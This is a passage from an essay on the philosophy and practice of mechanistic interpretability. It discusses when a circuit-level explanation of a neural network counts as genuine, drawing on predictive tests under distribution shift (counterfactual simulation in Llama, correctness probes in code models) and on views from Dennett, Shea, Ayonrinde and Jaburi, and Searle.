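A false explanation can pass every test on the inputs we have tried. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two inner neurons, h₁ and h₂. If h₁ copies x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and the output copies h₁, then x₂ has no effect on the output.

Suppose we only ever run this network on (0, 0) and (1, 1). On the correct account, x₁ determines h₁, which determines the output. On a rival account, x₂ determines h₁ instead. We can run both inputs and swap h₁ between them, but only a new input separates the accounts:

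| Test | Network's output | Prediction if x₁ matters | Prediction if x₂ matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run on 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 0, 0 with h₁ from 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 1, 1 with h₁ from 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run on 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the network never receives any other input, the two accounts agree about everything it does, but that doesn't make both correct, because we look inside a network to learn how it gets its outputs. We also hope to use what we learn on other inputs. If we discover that a network adds two numbers, we can predict its answer for pairs we have never tried. The rival account makes a false prediction for (0, 1) because it is wrong about the wiring. Adding the condition "as long as x₁ equals x₂" would remove the false prediction, but the account would still wrongly include an input that isn't connected to the output.

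Conditions of this kind are often reasonable, since many networks learn rules that work on nearly all inputs and fail on a few contrived ones. But no finite set of tests can guarantee that an explanation will hold on new inputs. We could number the inputs, test the first n, and build a network that receives each input's number and adds 1 to its answer whenever that number is higher than n. An explanation that left out the numbering would fit all n examples and fail on the next one. We therefore need some reason beyond the tests themselves to expect an explanation to hold on new inputs.

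### When an implementation explains

Geiger and colleagues use this expectation to separate implementation from explanation. They accept almost any reversible map as establishing that a network implements an algorithm, but they think an implementation explains much only if it helps us predict what the network will do in situations we haven't observed. They give three reasons to care about those situations. We see only a small sample of a system's behaviour. The system may keep learning, and we would like to know how further training will change it. A task such as summarising a text has no exact boundaries, so no benchmark covers all of it.

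Their example is a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. We might suppose she checks each pair for sameness and then compares the two results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows without learning the task again. If she fails, we would conclude that she represents sameness of faces at best, not sameness in general.

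The circuit with the variables D₁ and D₂ shows why the type of implementation matters for prediction. Under a suitable map, it implements the algorithm that compares pairs, but D₂ computes the answer from all four inputs in one step. Suppose further training teaches the circuit the right answers for arrows whenever the two shapes match. The circuit has no separate result for the arrows that it could reuse when the shapes differ, so we have no reason to expect the right answers in those cases. Geiger and colleagues say that an algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs well only if the parts that carry it out are native to how the system works.

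New inputs can also distinguish algorithms that give the same output on all the old ones. The two procedures for comparing pairs give the same output for every combination of 0s and 1s, but they differ when the first pair is a diamond and a square and the second is a diamond and a circle. The procedure that compares the objects within each pair returns "yes", because neither pair matches. The procedure that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth returns "no", because only the diamonds match.

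A correct account of the hand-built network's algorithm can fail to predict its output on larger numbers. On the input 0, 1, 0, 2, the network still answers "yes", as it should for two mismatched pairs. On 0, 1, 0, 200, the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no". This error is predictable from the weights but not from the algorithm. Anyone using the network on large numbers needs the more detailed description, while the short one is enough for everyone else.

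Geiger and colleagues think that the wish to predict may partly justify linear maps, although they expect some systems to need others. Yang and colleagues make the connection exact in a simple case. A researcher trains a probe to tell squares from circles using only red objects, then tests it on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−αd / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the average activations for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number. As before, α measures how nearly parallel the shape directions are for the two colours. If d is four times σ, the probe is wrong 2 per cent of the time when α is 1, 16 per cent when α is 0.5, and half the time when α is 0. But we need examples of blue objects to measure α, so we can't use the formula to predict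 the probe's error on a colour we have never seen.

### Predicting when a language model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether located variables help with prediction. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already an old and small model at the time. For each of five tasks, they took an algorithm proposed by earlier researchers and ran distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly, to find the algorithm's variables in the model. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm, and tried to predict which new prompts the model would get right.

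One task asks whether a price lies between two limits. The algorithm has one variable for "above the lower limit" and another for "below the upper limit". Suppose the new question is whether £6 lies between £4 and £9. In a method they call counterfactual simulation, the researchers copy the activations that should hold "above the lower limit" into a run on an ordinary question, such as whether $3 lies between $5 and $9. If the model has computed that £6 is above the lower limit, its answer to the dollar question should change from "no" to "yes". They repeat this with other ordinary questions and with the second variable. The more often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts, the more they expect its answer about pounds to be right.

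They compared it with two simpler methods. The first uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The second is a probe that uses the activations at the end of the prompt to predict directly whether the answer will be right. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores for confidence are the best from several versions of that method.

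| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits; new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name; names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions; extra option saying that A is correct | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
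| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter; reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes the team tried. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe was hardly better than guessing once the currency changed. It had apparently learned something that correlates with right answers only on familiar prompts.

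In the fifth task, the model sees two examples and then names the country a city is in. When both examples were cities in Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its successes equally well, at 0.93. When both were cities in Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent. Confidence then scored 0.74 at best, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

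These results support Geiger and colleagues' proposal, although some depend on how the researchers scored the answers. The score for prices was 0.856 when Huang and colleagues extracted a "yes" or "no" from the model's reply, but 0.624, no better than confidence, when they used the probability of the reply's first words. The advantage was also small for multiple-choice questions, where the proposed algorithm covers how the model picks an option but not how it solves the algebra or legal problem.

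A later test had mixed results. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then say whether each program was correct. They found six dimensions that control this verdict, and tested whether a probe on those dimensions could predict which verdicts were right when the programming language changed.

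When the researchers trained probes for Qwen3-Coder on one language and tested them on another, an ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67, but the probe on the six located dimensions fell only to 0.73. Probes on six random dimensions scored between 0.48 and 0.61. For gpt-oss, no method that used located dimensions did significantly better than the best alternative. When the researchers instead trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks that call software libraries, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder did worse than confidence.

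The advantage for Qwen3-Coder also came mainly from identifying the problems on which the model often gives wrong verdicts. When the researchers compared right and wrong verdicts on the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62.

Campos and colleagues also found that interchange intervention accuracy is a poor guide to predictive value. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps changed the verdict as intended 91 to 95 per cent of the time, yet the swapped dimensions predicted right verdicts no better than random dimensions did. In two earlier layers, swaps worked only 54 to 64 per cent of the time, but the dimensions predicted better. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch in a few early layers of Llama, although the two measures usually rose together. They suggested using predictive value to choose between two candidate locations that do equally well under swaps.

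The failure in gpt-oss is less surprising because the algorithm located there has only one inner variable, the verdict itself, and a model can represent a wrong verdict as strongly as a right one. The algorithm for prices includes the two comparisons that lead to the answer, so a missing comparison is a sign that something has gone wrong. The gpt-oss results are therefore evidence against treating a successful swap as an explanation, but weaker evidence against explanations that describe the steps.

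### Patterns that are there to find

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) gives a general reason to take predictive success seriously. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, one square every four steps. If we recognise a glider, we can predict where it will be after four hundred steps without working out every cell at every step, as long as it doesn't run into anything. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

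*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies this view to grammar. On this account, a rule of grammar can be real in a language model even if no hard-wired circuit corresponds to it. According to the paper, research into how models handle grammar is welcome but unlikely to give clean answers about which algorithms are "the real ones".

Dennett's test excludes many contorted maps. A map that makes an algorithm fit by storing the right output for every combination of values is about as long as the list of outputs, so it compresses nothing. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A standard theorem shows that switching languages adds at most the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for a large body of data, but the translator could easily be longer than an algorithm with three variables, so the choice of language could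 decide which of two short accounts is shorter.

All correct algorithms for a task give the same outputs, so compression can favour the one the network uses only if the data also include activations and the results of interventions.

Nicholas Shea proposed a stricter test in a 2007 paper. As Geiger and colleagues report it, we may say that a network represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal part in how the network generalises. The maps that fitted untrained Pythia models would fail this test, because they stopped working on new names and an untrained model has no skill at the task to generalise. A representation of sameness would pass if the network used it to handle shapes that were not in its training data.

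### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more strongly realist position. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They reason that the world and data from it have regularities, and that a network can do well on new data only if it learns some of these regularities and stores them in its internal structure. A network that has memorised random labels stores no such regularities, because random labels have none to learn.

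On one view, a network's structure has only one ideal description, called its "ur-explanation". An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step, not just in its outputs. In practice, the intermediate values it gives for each layer have to be close to the network's activations over a specified range of inputs.

The view that circuit explanations describe objective facts explains why a short account of a network can correctly predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody used to find the account. This would be a strange coincidence if researchers had merely imposed the account. The network that learned modular addition fits this argument well, since it answered new sums correctly only once it relied on a few frequencies.

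The definition of faithfulness is less successful. For the network that copies x₁, the false account that it copies x₂ still gives exactly the right values for h₁ and the output on (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the specified range contains only those inputs, this account is perfectly faithful. A wider range would exclude it, but someone has to decide how wide. The definition also needs a way to compare an algorithm's variables with a network's activations, so it leaves open which translations to allow.

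A complete copy of the network would match every activation too, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compact. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes good explanations as ones that compress observations by exploiting regularities. They recognise that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They separately conjecture that people can understand what networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider it necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. They also accept that some networks contain memorised answers or unreliable shortcuts. An accurate account of such a network might be long and untidy, and a neat algorithm would then be the wrong explanation even if people found it easier to use.

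### How much prediction can settle

Counterfactual simulation beat the model's confidence when the currency changed, and once we fix the model, the prompts and the scoring rule, that result does not depend on anyone's preferences. But our interests affect which predictions we ask for. A bank might want to know how a model handles unfamiliar currencies, while its developer wants to know what further training will do, and different accounts could be best for each. Geiger and colleagues accept this, saying that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them.

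It is also possible to predict a model's behaviour without a correct account of its mechanism. A model's confidence often predicts whether its answer is right but doesn't show how the model reached it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that accurate prediction doesn't by itself establish a mechanism that we can manipulate. For example, a probe can be very accurate even when pushing activations along the direction it found doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an explanation both to match the model under interventions and to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

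The supposed carry variable in Llama passed swaps on new sums, and the school algorithm predicts nearly all of Llama's ordinary answers. Even together, these results may not be enough to show that the variable is real, because other controls, such as removing the plane that supposedly held the carry, raised doubts. If we want prediction to expose false features, we have to predict what happens when parts are removed as well as what happens on new inputs.

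Sometimes there are no new inputs to test. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, and the accounts that place "at least one input is 1" in different neurons predict the same outputs on all of them. Dennett accepted that ties could occur in more serious cases too. He imagined two people who find different patterns in the same noisy data and both do well by betting on their predictions, though each makes some errors. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which pattern was the real one. For networks, we can often break such a tie with another experiment. If two accounts also predict the same result for every intervention, as with "same" and "different", they differ only in the names they use.

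Successful predictions about a network don't refute Searle's claim that nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one, and he would probably call them irrelevant to it. Geiger and colleagues largely avoid that dispute, because they set weak conditions for implementation and stricter ones for explanation.

Computational descriptions can help predict a model's behaviour, which answers Searle's complaint that they explain nothing. The complaint is fair for his example of a nail that computes how far to travel. But researchers used the description of Llama as checking a price against two limits to choose which activations to swap, and the results helped them predict its mistakes in a currency they had not used to find the variables. Searle could accept those predictions and still refuse to call the process a computation, but his refusal wouldn't change what anyone should expect the model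 to do.
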